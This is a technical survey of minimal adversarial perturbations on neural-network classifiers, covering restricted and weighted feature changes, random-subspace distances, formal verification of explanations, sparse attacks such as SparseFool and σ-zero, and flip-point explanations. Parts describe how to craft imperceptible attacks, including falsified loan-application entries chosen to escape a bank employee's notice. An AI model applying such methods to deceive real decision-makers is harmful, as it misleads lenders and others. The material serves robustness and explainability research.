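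Fixing a feature is equivalent to setting its lower and upper bounds equal, so FAB's projection within bounds already handles fixed features. However, Croce and Hein choose the nearest class using the dual norm of the full gradient, which ignores the bounds. When features are fixed through the bounds, this rule should change as well, or the search may keep moving toward a class that is far away or unreachable.

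For linear scores, a simple test shows whether a rival can be reached within the bounds. The test moves every allowed feature to whichever of its limits gives the rival the larger margin. This produces the largest margin the bounds allow, so if it is still negative, no allowed change can make it positive. The bank could use this test to tell an applicant that no reduction in debt will be enough on its own.

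### Moving within a slice

If the features outside S keep their values, the possible inputs form a slice of the input space. With two features, if only feature a can change, the slice is a horizontal line. A curved boundary generally meets the slice at a different point from the nearest crossing in the full space, so we cannot derive the restricted answer from the unrestricted one.

The ellipse f = a² + 4b² − 4 with the starting point (1, 0.5) shows the difference. The nearest crossing is (1.111, 0.832), at a distance of 0.350. Resetting b to 0.5 gives (1.111, 0.5), which closes only 12% of the gap between f and zero. The actual crossings within the slices are at other points.

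| Features that may change | First step lands at | Length of first step | Nearest crossing | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.447 | (1.111, 0.832) | 0.350 |
| a only | (2, 0.5) | 1.000 | (1.732, 0.5) | 0.732 |
| b only | (1, 1) | 0.500 | (1, 0.866) | 0.366 |

Based on the gradient at the start, restricting the change to a should multiply the distance by 2.24. The true factor is 2.09. The estimate is decent on this smooth curve, but the restricted and unrestricted searches visit different points, where the gradients differ. In a neural network with many linear pieces, the two searches can soon have little in common. The restricted search therefore has to start afresh and compute its own gradients within the slice.

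Restricting the change to a chosen set S of features needs no new theory, because with the other features held constant, f is a function of fewer variables and boundary projection works as usual. The corrections for DeepFool's errors still apply too. At the nearest boundary point reachable by changing only the features in S, the change must be parallel to the gradient restricted to S, provided the boundary is smooth there and no bound on the feature values limits the change. SuperDeepFool's re-projection can work toward this condition if it also sets the gradient's entries outside S to zero.

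The restriction also provides a check on a search. Adding features to S can never increase the true minimum, because every change allowed before is still allowed. If a search returns a longer change for the larger set than for the smaller one, it has missed the shorter change it already found. This check exposes some errors without an exact solver, but it doesn't show how close the shorter change is to the true minimum.

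### Fixed features as very costly ones

Instead of forbidding a change, we can make it expensive. A weighted norm gives each feature j a cost cⱼ and measures a move by

√(c₁r₁² + c₂r₂² + …)

To find the shortest move in this norm, multiply each feature by √cⱼ. In the new units the weighted norm is the ordinary ℓ2 norm, and the slope of feature j becomes wⱼ/√cⱼ. Applying the usual projection and converting back gives

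rⱼ = −f(x) · (wⱼ/cⱼ) / (w₁²/c₁ + w₂²/c₂ + …)

For f = 3a + 4b − 10 at the origin, keep the cost of a at 1 and raise the cost of b.

| Cost of b | Change in a | Change in b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 3.33 | 0.0004 |

As the weight on a grows, the move approaches the restricted projection with only a held fixed, provided the slice contains a crossing. If it doesn't, the two differ. For the rival with gradient (4, 0), the weighted search changes a by 2.5 however large the weight is, because no other change helps. It returns this move without warning, although the person who set the weight may have meant that a must not change. Setting equal lower and upper bounds on a would have shown that no allowed change reaches the boundary.

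The same formula explains why the units mattered in the loan example. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands makes every change in income numerically ten times as large, which has the same effect as giving income a cost of 100. People who choose the units are therefore also setting the costs, usually without noticing.

A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the data, so that one unit is a typical difference between people. The size of a change then no longer depends on the units of measurement, but it still doesn't reflect how hard the change is to make. Income and debt might vary equally across the bank's customers, while one of them is far harder for a given customer to change.

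Fixing a feature removes its scale from the calculation, because the feature no longer appears in w_S. The scales of the remaining features still matter if there is more than one. The factor |w| / |w_S|, however, depends on the units of both the fixed and the remaining features. Saying that a restriction "doubles the distance" is meaningful for the pixels of an image, which share a unit, but it means little for a table of ages, incomes and numbers of accounts until someone has justified the scaling.

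### Random subspaces

How much longer does the change get if S is small? For a chosen S the answer depends on the slopes in it, but for a random subspace there is a simple rule. Fawzi and his two colleagues, who also wrote the DeepFool paper, showed that restricting the change to a random m-dimensional subspace of d dimensions multiplies the minimum by about

√(d/m)

A random subspace captures, on average, a share m/d of the squared length of any given gradient, and putting s = m/d into 1/√s gives the rule. With 1% of the dimensions, the shortest change is about 10 times as long as with all of them. Adversarial perturbations of images are often hundreds of times smaller than the image, so one that is 10 times as long may still be hard to see.

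For flat boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues prove that with a single rival class and 250 dimensions, the true factor is between 0.90 and 1.13 times √(d/m) with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee gets weaker with more classes, because the estimate has to hold for every rival at once. For a thousand classes, a 98% guarantee requires a wider range, from 0.81 to 1.31 times √(d/m).

The bounds become very loose when m is 1 and the search runs along a single random line, because that line may be almost parallel to the boundary and meet it extremely far away. Typically, though, the factor is on the order of √d, or about 400 for a large photograph. This explains how a network can withstand random noise and still fail under a tiny computed perturbation.

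For curved boundaries, the theorem also requires that a ball of a certain size can touch the boundary at any point, from either side, without crossing it. The ball's radius must be at least about 5(d/m)D, where D is the distance from x to the boundary. If m is 1% of d, the radius must be at least about 500D. Under this condition, the theorem guarantees a factor between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m), with some further allowance when m is small.

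The condition is strict because a restricted move goes mostly sideways. To get D closer to the boundary, it travels about √(d/m) · D. Over a sideways distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends away by roughly t²/(2R), which here is about (d/m)D²/(2R). This is small compared with D only if R is much larger than (d/m)D.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four image classifiers. For 1,000 random images per network, they compared the shortest change found in a random subspace with the shortest found without that restriction. The table divides the ratio of the first length to the second by the predicted ratio, √(d/m), so a value of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

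| Network | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

These averages are close to 1. The ratios for individual images vary more, especially on MNIST, where 1% of the 784 dimensions is only about 8 and the standard deviation is 0.34. Both distances come from a search method similar to DeepFool, so both may be too long, though some of the error could cancel in the ratio.

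They inferred from the good fit that the boundaries are nearly flat, and supported this with pictures of the boundary in planes spanned by the shortest perturbation and a random direction. Near-flatness in those planes is a weaker condition than the theorem's, which limits the sharpest bend anywhere. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose curvature Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured, the gradient can turn by one radian in about a seventh of the distance to the boundary, so the theorem's condition may well fail there. The rule could still hold, because Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries bend less in random directions than in the directions that contain close crossings.

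Each direction in a random subspace mixes all the pixels, so the subspace is bound to capture a little of any gradient, whereas a chosen set of pixels captures only the gradient components for those pixels. If a single pixel carried the entire gradient, a random 1% of the pixels would miss it 99 times out of 100, and then no change to them would help reach the boundary. In the two-feature example, the random-subspace estimate is √(2/1) ≈ 1.41, while the true factors are 1.67 for a and 1.25 for b.

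Fawzi and colleagues also tried a partly random subspace, in which the change could consist only of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", in random sizes and positions and with any intensity. The image had 228 times as many dimensions as this subspace, so the rule predicts a factor of about 15. The change flipped the network's decision, and the words were invisible in the picture.

### Which features a network relies on

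The distance to the boundary within a subspace measures how sensitive the network is to changes in those directions. A short distance means that a small change flips the decision, while a very long one means that changes in those directions have practically no effect on it. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, used DeepFool within subspaces to measure these distances. They ignored the legal range of pixel values because they needed distances, not realistic images.

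They first tried the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. The data had 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on these points and, for comparison, a logistic regression, whose boundary is flat. The table gives the median distance to the boundary.

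| Directions in which the point may move | Network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The 99 noise directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| 3 random directions within the noise | 102 | 193 |
| 3 random directions out of all 100 | 27.9 | 12.1 |

Both models are by far the most sensitive to the direction that matters. They are still somewhat sensitive to the noise, because some of the noise in a finite training set happens to correlate with the classes and the models learn it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear classifier, this effect fades as the training set grows.

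The last row shows why the choice of directions matters. Three random directions contain a little of the separating one, so the distance is far below that for pure noise. The rule of Fawzi and colleagues predicts 2.5 × √(100/3), or about 14, which is close to the value for logistic regression and half the value for the network. (The paper prints the factor upside down, which would be √(3/100) here.) When the directions cut across the features a network uses, all subspaces give similar distances, and we learn little from the measurement.

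For real images, nobody knows the right directions, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was much closer in the low frequencies than in the high ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

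To test whether the pattern came from the networks' architecture or from the images, they swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of distances largely swapped too, so it must come mainly from the data.

Another experiment removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these filtered images had a decision boundary that was far away along high-frequency directions. Training a network on the original images and then for a few more epochs on the filtered ones had the same effect. The network trained only on the original images classified 93% of ordinary test images correctly but only 27% of filtered ones, so it relied on fine texture. The network trained on filtered images classified about 90% of the ordinary ones correctly.

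These checks make the method more convincing than the distances alone would. DeepFool's distances can be several times too long. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues chose it partly because they thought slower attacks find very similar perturbations, but later comparisons contradict this belief. If DeepFool's error were larger in the high frequencies than in the low ones, it could create part of the pattern, but not the drop in accuracy from 93% to 27%.

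If the decision boundary is far away along a set of directions, the network is insensitive to them, but the data may still contain useful information there. For example, ordinary networks trained on MNIST are insensitive to high frequencies, but when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on MNIST images with the low frequencies removed, it classified 98.7% of such images correctly.

Adversarial training also changes which directions a network uses. In all three datasets, it increased the distance to the boundary most at high frequencies, even though the perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 were almost entirely low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues take this as evidence that small shifts of the training points in some directions can make a network insensitive to quite different directions.

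### No crossing found, or none exists

A restricted search often ends without finding a crossing, either because the slice contains none or because the search missed it. Two small examples show that the search's behaviour does not reliably indicate which reason applies.

Boundary projection can fail to take a step even when changing only the free features could reach the boundary. An example is f = 2·max(0, a − 1) + 4b − 10 at (a, b) = (0, 0), with only a free. The ReLU term max(0, a − 1) is inactive at this point, so the slope in a is zero and the method cannot move, although f crosses zero at a = 6.

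The opposite happens with the ellipse if we start outside it at (3, 1.5) and again free only a. The ellipse reaches no higher than b = 1, so the slice at b = 1.5 misses it, although the nearest crossing without the restriction is only 1.6 away. The search still finds a slope at every point, so it keeps stepping. Starting from 3, a goes to 0.67, −3.42, −0.98, 2.07, −0.17 and 14.5, and it never converges.

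If a search finds a crossing, anyone can confirm it by checking the label. Proving that none exists requires a verifier, a program that reasons about all the allowed inputs at once. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses the term "robustness query" for the question of whether any change of at most ε to each feature in S can alter the decision. The verifier proves that no such change exists, finds one, or fails to decide.

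Verifiers for ReLU networks usually work by branch and bound. They first compute an upper bound on any rival's margin within the allowed range. In the ReLU example, if a may go up to 5, the ReLU's output is at most 4, so f is at most −2 and the proof is complete. If the bound is positive and the verifier has found no counterexample, it picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one with that unit active and one with it inactive. Each case is closer to a linear problem and allows a tighter bound. The number of cases can double with every split, so practical verifiers have a time limit, and "unknown" usually means that they reached it.

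The answer holds only for the given ε, and a counterexample can be anywhere within that range. To find the smallest change in the ℓ∞ norm, we would have to repeat the query with smaller and smaller ε.

#### Building a verified set

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses such queries to find features that explain a decision in the strict sense that, if those features stay fixed, no change of up to ε in the others can alter the decision. Its algorithm goes through the features one at a time.

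1. Start with no free features.
2. Free the next feature along with those already free, and ask the verifier whether any allowed change alters the decision.
3. If the verifier proves that none does, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again, add it to the explanation and keep the counterexample.
4. Go back to step 2 until no features are left.

The features that are still free at the end form an allowed set S, and provably no change within ε to these features alone crosses the decision boundary. Each feature in the explanation comes with a counterexample, an input that differs from the original in that feature and some of the free ones and receives a different decision.

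If the verifier always reaches an answer, one pass guarantees that no single feature in the explanation is superfluous. The set of free features only grows, so a counterexample found early is still available at the end. Even then, a different order of features might lead to a smaller explanation. Wu and colleagues start with the features that affect the network's confidence least. On MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, this reduced the average explanation to 181 pixels, from 294 with a random order.

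On MNIST, an explanation took about three minutes with ε at 5% of the pixel range, and on traffic signs about 14 minutes with ε at 0.5%. A faster verifier that only computes bounds and never splits took under two minutes on MNIST, but it often returned "unknown". The algorithm includes features with that result in the explanation, so the average size rose to 331 pixels. Fixing those pixels still guarantees the decision, but not all of them need to be fixed.

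The choice of ε matters at least as much as the verifier. For one image of a zero, the explanation contained no pixels when ε was 1%, because no change of that size to the whole image could alter the decision. As ε increased, the explanation included more and more pixels.

Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors, an older method that picks out the important segments of an image but offers no proof. They kept the chosen segments and replaced the rest with parts of other images. After 10 replacements, 85 of 100 MNIST explanations still appeared sound. After 1,000, only 37 did. The comparison with VeriX is somewhat unequal, since these replacements can be far larger than the changes VeriX allows for. Still, the drop shows that passing a few such tests is weak evidence that an explanation is sound.

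#### Larger networks

De Palma and colleagues' algorithm, FaVeX, speeds up the procedure by testing large groups of features at once and halving a group if the proof fails. Once the proof fails for a single feature, FaVeX tests the remaining features one by one. It also reuses the splits from the previous query, which usually differs from the current one by just one feature.

FaVeX also restricts its search for counterexamples. It starts from the point that came closest to a different decision in the previous query, holds all the features from that query at their current values, and varies only the newly freed feature. This covers a tiny but promising part of the input space. On networks with 20 to 100 ReLUs, FaVeX was up to 16 times faster than earlier procedures using the same verifier.

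Networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs remain difficult. De Palma and colleagues ran the standard procedure on a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 ReLUs that had been trained to be easier to verify. Averaged over three images, the procedure took seven hours per image and left 731 features in the explanation. It found no counterexamples, so every feature left in the explanation was there only because the verifier had run out of time.

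De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a different kind of explanation that keeps the undecided features separate. While testing the remaining features, the algorithm lets the undecided ones vary too, which makes the allowed set larger and counterexamples easier to find. On the same three images, the algorithm took under two hours and found counterexamples for 467 features on average.

However, the claim about each of them is weaker. A counterexample now shows that the decision can change if the feature varies together with the irrelevant and undecided features. It doesn't show that varying the feature with only the irrelevant ones would be enough. About 266 features per image remained undecided, and when these varied together with the irrelevant features, the verifier could neither find a change in the decision nor rule one out.

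## Methods that choose the features themselves

### Counting changed features

The restricted projection needs an allowed set S chosen in advance. But an attacker may want to change as few pixels as possible, or a loan applicant as few entries on a form, without caring which ones. The search then has to find both the set and the change, while minimising the number of changed features. This number is called the ℓ0 norm, although it isn't a true norm, because doubling a change doesn't double the count.

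On a flat boundary, sorting the features solves the problem. The most a feature can contribute to closing the gap is the size of its slope times the distance it can still move in the helpful direction. The method takes features in order, largest contribution first, until they cover the gap. For f = 3a + 4b − 10 at the origin, the gap is 10. If a is limited to 5 and b to 2, a can contribute 15 and b only 8, so changing a alone is enough.

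In a neural network, the contribution of one feature depends on the others. Take three features between 0 and 1, all starting at 0, and

f = 4·max(0, a + b − 1) + c − 2

No single feature can make f positive. Raising c and either a or b to 1 leaves f at −1, but raising a and b together brings it to 2. At the start, the slope of f is zero in both a and b, so a search guided by the gradient would begin with c.

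To guarantee that it changes the fewest features possible, a search may have to test features in sets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which form about 4.8 billion sets of three and about 6 × 10³⁰ sets of eleven. Gradient descent can't minimise the number of changed features directly either. Each changed feature adds 1 to the count whether it moves by 0.1 or by 10, so there is no slope to follow.

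### The ℓ1 norm as a substitute

Most methods minimise the ℓ1 norm instead. On a flat boundary without limits, this selects a single feature, as in the loan example, because t units of change close at most t times the largest slope, and they close that much only if all of them go to the steepest feature (or to several that tie for steepest). The ℓ1 projection therefore changes the feature d with the largest |w_d| by

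r_d = −f(x) / w_d

and leaves the rest alone, which gives the earlier step (0, 2.5).

Repeating the ℓ1 step fails when a feature reaches its limit before f reaches zero. If b cannot exceed 2, clipping leaves the point at (0, 2), where f is still −2. The next ℓ1 step selects b again, because the slopes have not changed, and clipping cancels the whole step. The search therefore stays at (0, 2), whereas DeepFool's clipped ℓ2 steps still moved slowly towards the boundary.

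Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *SparseFool*, measured the effect of clipping on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. DeepFool with ℓ1 steps flipped the decision on almost every image and changed only 0.037% of the pixels on average, but it ignored the legal range of pixel values. After clipping to that range, only 13% of the images still had a different label. Clipping inside the loop did not help, as we would expect from the example. Clipping affects ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes much less because they are spread over so many pixels that few leave the range.

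### SparseFool step by step

SparseFool stops considering a feature once it has reached its limit. For a flat boundary, it works like this:

1. Choose the steepest feature that it has not used yet.
2. Move that feature far enough to close the remaining gap.
3. If the feature is now past its limit, set it to the limit.
4. If a gap remains, mark the feature as used and go back to 1.

In the example, b rises to its limit of 2, and then a rises by 0.67 to reach the boundary. The result, (0.67, 2), has the smallest possible total change, 2.67, because each step changes the steepest feature that can still move. Croce and Hein's ℓ1 version of FAB solves the same bounded problem exactly. Even on a flat boundary, the smallest total change need not involve the fewest features. This solution changes two, but changing a alone by 3.33 would also reach the boundary.

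For a curved boundary, SparseFool repeats this calculation in a loop:

1. Run ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool from the current point to find a point x_B on or just past the boundary.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at x_B, which gives the direction perpendicular to the boundary there.
3. Treat the boundary as flat through x_B, and solve the ℓ1 problem from the current point feature by feature, within the limits.
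4. If the label is still the original one, repeat from the new point.

When the boundary is the ellipse f = a² + 4b² − 4 = 0 and the search starts from (1, 0.5), DeepFool supplies the point (1.2, 0.9), where the gradient of f is (2.4, 7.2). The gradient is larger in b, so SparseFool raises b by 0.467 and leaves a unchanged. The search ends at (1, 0.967) because the decision has changed. Raising b by 0.366 would have been enough, so a line search at the end would make the change smaller. If b could not exceed 0.8, SparseFool would set b to 0.8 and raise a to 1.5, although 1.2 would be enough.

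One round is often not enough, because a large change to a few pixels can move the image out of the area where the boundary is nearly flat. Modas and colleagues therefore aim past x_B, at λ times its distance from the current point. With λ close to 1, SparseFool changes fewer pixels than with larger values, but it needs more rounds and fails more often. Modas and colleagues used λ = 1 for MNIST and λ = 3 for CIFAR-10.

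### The results of 2019

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with two older attacks. JSMA picks pixels by how strongly they affect the scores. The one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary search over a fixed number of pixels, which Modas and colleagues increased from one until the attack succeeded. The tests covered all 10,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 4,000 images from ImageNet. The table gives the median share of pixels changed, with the average time per image in brackets.

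| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66% (0.14 s) | 4.85% (0.66 s) | 9.43% (310 s) |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.07% (0.34 s) | 2.25% (6.3 s) | 0.15% (103 s) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27% (0.69 s) | 3.91% (8.7 s) | 0.20% (167 s) |

SparseFool flipped the decision on 99.9% of the digits and on all the colour images. On four ImageNet networks it also succeeded on every image, changing 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels in 5 to 10 seconds. Setting the same number of randomly chosen colour values to zero or full intensity flipped only 10% to 18% of the images, so the choice of pixels matters.

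The comparison with JSMA is a little unfair, since JSMA targeted a randomly chosen class and SparseFool a nearby one. The one-pixel attack is so slow that it was run on only 100 images per network. On CIFAR-10, though, it needed to change only about 2 of the 1,024 pixels, while SparseFool changed 11 to 13, so SparseFool was far from the minimum. Modas and colleagues accept this in exchange for speed.

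A few strongly altered pixels are easy to see. Allowing each value to move at most δ from its original level, on the scale from 0 to 255, makes the changes less visible. Modas and colleagues report that the number of changed pixels stays almost constant once δ exceeds about 25. In their two sample pictures, however, the share of changed pixels was almost five times as large with δ = 30 as with the full range, which doesn't fit this very well.

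### Newer sparse attacks

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can handle. A feature changed by r contributes

r² / (r² + σ)

with σ = 0.001 and pixel values between 0 and 1. An unchanged pixel contributes 0, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09 and a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91, so the sum is close to the number of substantially changed features. The attack follows the gradient of this sum (divided by the number of features) plus a penalty for keeping the original label.

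On its own, this would leave tiny changes on every pixel, so after each step σ-zero resets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the classifier gives the image a different label and lowers it while the label is the original one. σ-zero can therefore restore a pixel it changed earlier, but SparseFool has no step that does this.

The next table gives the median number of changed values and the time per image on a robust digit classifier, a robust CIFAR-10 network and an ordinary ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The boundary walk is the attack by Brendel and colleagues.

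| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 469 (1.1 s) | 3,072 (11.3 s) | not run |
| FMN | 29 (0.2 s) | 26 (0.6 s) | 12 (0.7 s) |
| Boundary walk | 19 (0.8 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 7 (232 s) |
| σ-zero | 16 (0.3 s) | 11 (0.7 s) | 5 (1.2 s) |

SparseFool's result on CIFAR-10 looks wrong. Its median of 3,072 changed values is every value in the image, and it flipped only 56% of the images. Modas and colleagues reported changing 2.4% of the pixels for their own adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The networks differ, but a gap this large suggests a problem with the implementation or its default settings, or perhaps a count that includes rounding errors. Comparing σ-zero with FMN and the boundary walk is more informative, and σ-zero does better than both.

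σ-zero doesn't always find the fewest features, though. On another CIFAR-10 network, a fixed-budget attack flipped the decision for 84.6% of the images by changing at most 50 values, compared with 82.7% for σ-zero.

In July 2026, σ-zero was still the strongest single attack for the ℓ0 norm. When Scionis and colleagues used their greedy algorithm to divide 12,000 queries among ℓ0 attacks, it assigned 8,500 to σ-zero, 3,200 to PDPGD and 300 to FMN. However, Pintor and Biggio worked on both σ-zero and this study, and AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version that could serve as an outside comparison.

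### Adding features one at a time for an explanation

A short list of changes also helps a person who wants a decision explained. *Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for building one.

1. Compute the gradient of the desired class's score, and select the feature with the largest entry that is not on the list yet.
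2. Adjust the values of all the features on the list together, for several hundred optimisation steps.
3. Stop if the desired class has reached a set probability (0.5 for loan data, 0.9 for images and text). Otherwise go back to 1.

The second step searches for values that give the input roughly the same class scores as training examples of the desired class, with a penalty on the distance from the original, rather than for the nearest crossing of the decision boundary. (The printed formula adds up the differences over all classes before taking the size of the total, so a score that is too high could cancel one that is too low. Presumably each class should count separately.) When the scores were not matched, the method turned handwritten digits into images that the network classified as another digit but that looked to people much like the originals.

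For 1,000 applicants in each of two loan datasets with about two dozen features, the method changed 1.05 and 1.01 features on average. An optimisation method based on Wachter and colleagues' work changed 16.3 and 4.6. Growing Sphere made smaller changes, with ℓ2 lengths of 0.18 and 0.12 compared with the method's 0.39 and 0.33, by spreading them over seven to nine features.

Advice to change a single feature can also be strange. In the worked example from the first dataset, the network approves the loan if the applicant's number of credit inquiries in the past six months rises slightly from zero. Lenders normally count such inquiries against an applicant, so the example may reflect a flaw in the network, which was right on 70.8% of the test cases, more than a way to get a loan.

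Another weakness of selecting by gradient is that the printed algorithm takes the gradient at the original input every time, which fixes the order of selection at the start. In the example with max(0, a + b − 1), it would select c first, although a and b are enough without it. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their selection rule is not optimal and may take extra rounds.

### Weighting features instead of excluding them

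Another reason to prefer some features is that people check them less closely. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) imagine a loan applicant who enters false information. A bank employee will check the income carefully but may not notice a wrong number of pets. Their attack, LowProFool, can change any feature, but it measures the change by a weighted norm in which feature j has weight vⱼ², where vⱼ represents how closely an expert would look at that feature. They had no experts to ask, so for vⱼ they used the strength of the feature's correlation with the correct decision.

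LowProFool has no projection step, although *TabAttackBench* (2025) describes it as an updated version of DeepFool. It follows the gradient of the loss for the desired class plus a multiple of the weighted norm, which makes it more like Carlini–Wagner. It clips each feature to the range found in the data and returns the successful point with the smallest weighted norm.

On four credit datasets, LowProFool changed 86% to 97% of the decisions, and DeepFool changed practically all of them. LowProFool's changes were 1.2 to 2.7 times as long as DeepFool's in the plain ℓ2 norm but, as intended, 20% to 60% shorter in the weighted one. These averages leave out the applicants on whom each attack failed, which probably helps LowProFool. On the Australian dataset, LowProFool's average change was about four times the distance to the most similar other applicant, even in the weighted norm, so the altered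 applications were still conspicuous.

The weights may not reflect what an expert would notice. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) found LowProFool the least imperceptible of three attacks without a fixed budget, behind DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, partly because it made larger changes to features that normally vary little. Such a feature may correlate weakly with the decision and so get a low weight, even though an unusual value would stand out.

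Other attacks on tabular data, such as FIGA (which *TabAttackBench* also covers), instead change the most influential features, because these affect the decision most.

### Different answers on the same boundary

The approaches give different answers for f = 3a + 4b − 10 at the origin when feature a is limited to 5. The weighted norm in the table counts changes to b double.

| Approach | No limit on b | b at most 2 | Question it answers |
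|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set containing only a | (3.33, 0) | (3.33, 0) | How far must a move if b stays the same? |
| ℓ1 search | (0, 2.5) | (0.67, 2) | What is the smallest total change? |
| Weighted norm | (2.31, 0.77) | (2.31, 0.77) | What is the cheapest change if b costs more? |
| Fewest features | a or b alone | a alone | How few features are enough? |

An applicant who cannot reduce a debt needs a fixed set of changeable features that leaves the debt out. The ℓ1 search might change only the debt, and the weighted norm would still change it somewhat. If the applicant could change either of two features but wanted to change only one, the fixed set might contain the wrong one, and the ℓ1 search could change both.

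Like the weighted answer, the ℓ1 answer depends on the units. If we recorded a in units twice as large, its slope would be 6 instead of 3, and the ℓ1 search would change a rather than b. The smallest number of features needed to reach the boundary would stay the same, because changing the units doesn't affect which features can reach it.

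## Explanations built from the nearest crossing

### Distance, direction and point

The refused loan applicant has an income of $40,000 and debts of $50,000. In the ℓ2 norm, the nearest crossing is at an income of $52,000 and debts of $34,000. The distance to it, 2 units, measures how secure the refusal is. If the distance were 0.01, a $100 error on the form could have caused the refusal. The direction, (1.2, −1.6), shows that debt matters more than income near this applicant. The crossing itself is a counterfactual explanation, because an applicant with slightly better figures than those at the crossing would have got the loan.

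In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) use the decision boundary to explain a neural network's decisions. They call any point on the boundary a flip point. To find the one closest to an input x, they minimise the distance to x while requiring two classes to tie. With ten classes they solve nine such problems, one for each class other than the predicted one, and also require that no third class scores higher than the tied pair.

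They don't use projection steps. They give the whole problem to general optimisation software, usually an interior-point algorithm, which is a standard method for problems with constraints. It starts its search at x. If that fails, for example because the gradients almost vanish, they use a method of their own:

1. Alter the network so that x itself is on the boundary. This means shifting the constants in the last layer until the two classes tie at x, and changing the slopes of the hidden units so that the gradients neither vanish nor explode.
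2. Change the altered network part of the way back to the original one.
3. Find the closest flip point for this intermediate network, starting from the previous flip point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the original network is back.

Between one and ten stages worked best. For images, the whole computation took less than a second on a 2017 laptop. The networks use a smooth activation function instead of ReLUs, so a gradient exists everywhere.

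The problem is non-convex, so this method can't guarantee the nearest crossing either. The same two researchers report in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* that their own algorithm and those in three software packages almost always converged to the same point. For fewer than 5% of the images, the interior-point algorithms found a closer point. The agreement is encouraging, but searches that start from the same image can all miss the same distant crossing.

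### A flip point at 0.178 and an attack at 0.494

*Investigating Decision Boundaries* also compares flip points with a fixed-budget attack. The network classified each CIFAR-10 photograph as a ship or a plane, using 200 wavelet coefficients (numbers that describe an image's patterns at several scales) instead of pixels. For one ship, the closest flip point was 0.178 away, while an attack that minimised the loss for "plane" within a radius of 0.5 ended 0.494 away.

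The attack went so much farther mainly because it kept raising the network's confidence in the mistake after crossing the boundary. The straight line from the ship to the attack's end point crosses the boundary much earlier, and it is only 12.7 degrees from the direction of the closest flip point. If the boundary is roughly flat there, the line crosses it at a distance of about 0.182. A line search along this line would then have removed almost all of the extra distance.

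Still, presenting the attack's result as an explanation would overstate the necessary change by a factor of 2.8. For another image, the closest flip point was 2.14 away, so an attack with a fixed radius of 0.5 fails and doesn't show how far away the boundary is.

Linearizing once at the image estimates the distance to the boundary too inaccurately to replace a search. The estimate was too short by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some more distant ones.

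### Distance as a warning of mistakes

The distance to the boundary depends on the gaps between a network's scores and on how fast those gaps change with the input. The softmax probability, which many people treat as the network's confidence in a decision, depends only on the gaps. Where the gaps change quickly, a network can give a class a probability near 1 even though the input is very close to the boundary.

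Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained two networks to classify digits, each on half of the MNIST training images. For more than 73% of the misclassified images, the network assigned the wrong class a probability of at least 80%, but most of these images were close to the boundary. One network classified an 8 as a 3 with a probability of 98%, although the image was only 0.16 from the boundary with 8 and at least 0.56 from the boundary with every other class. Whenever a misclassified image was close to a flip point, the correct class had the closest flip point or tied for it.

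They found the same pattern in a set of 569 breast tumours. In the test set, the average distance to the boundary was 0.022 for incorrect predictions and 0.103 for correct ones, while every incorrect prediction had a probability of at least 97.4%. But the test set was a fifth of the 569 cases and accuracy was 94.7%, so the average for incorrect predictions comes from only about six cases. Correct predictions can lie close to the boundary, so a small distance is a reason to check a prediction but doesn't prove it wrong.

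The distance can also be used to identify the training examples that shape the boundary. A network trained only on the 9,463 digits within 0.75 of a flip point classified 97.9% of the test images correctly. Accuracy was 96.2% with the same number of randomly chosen digits and 90.6% with the digits farthest from the boundary.

### From the direction to an attribution

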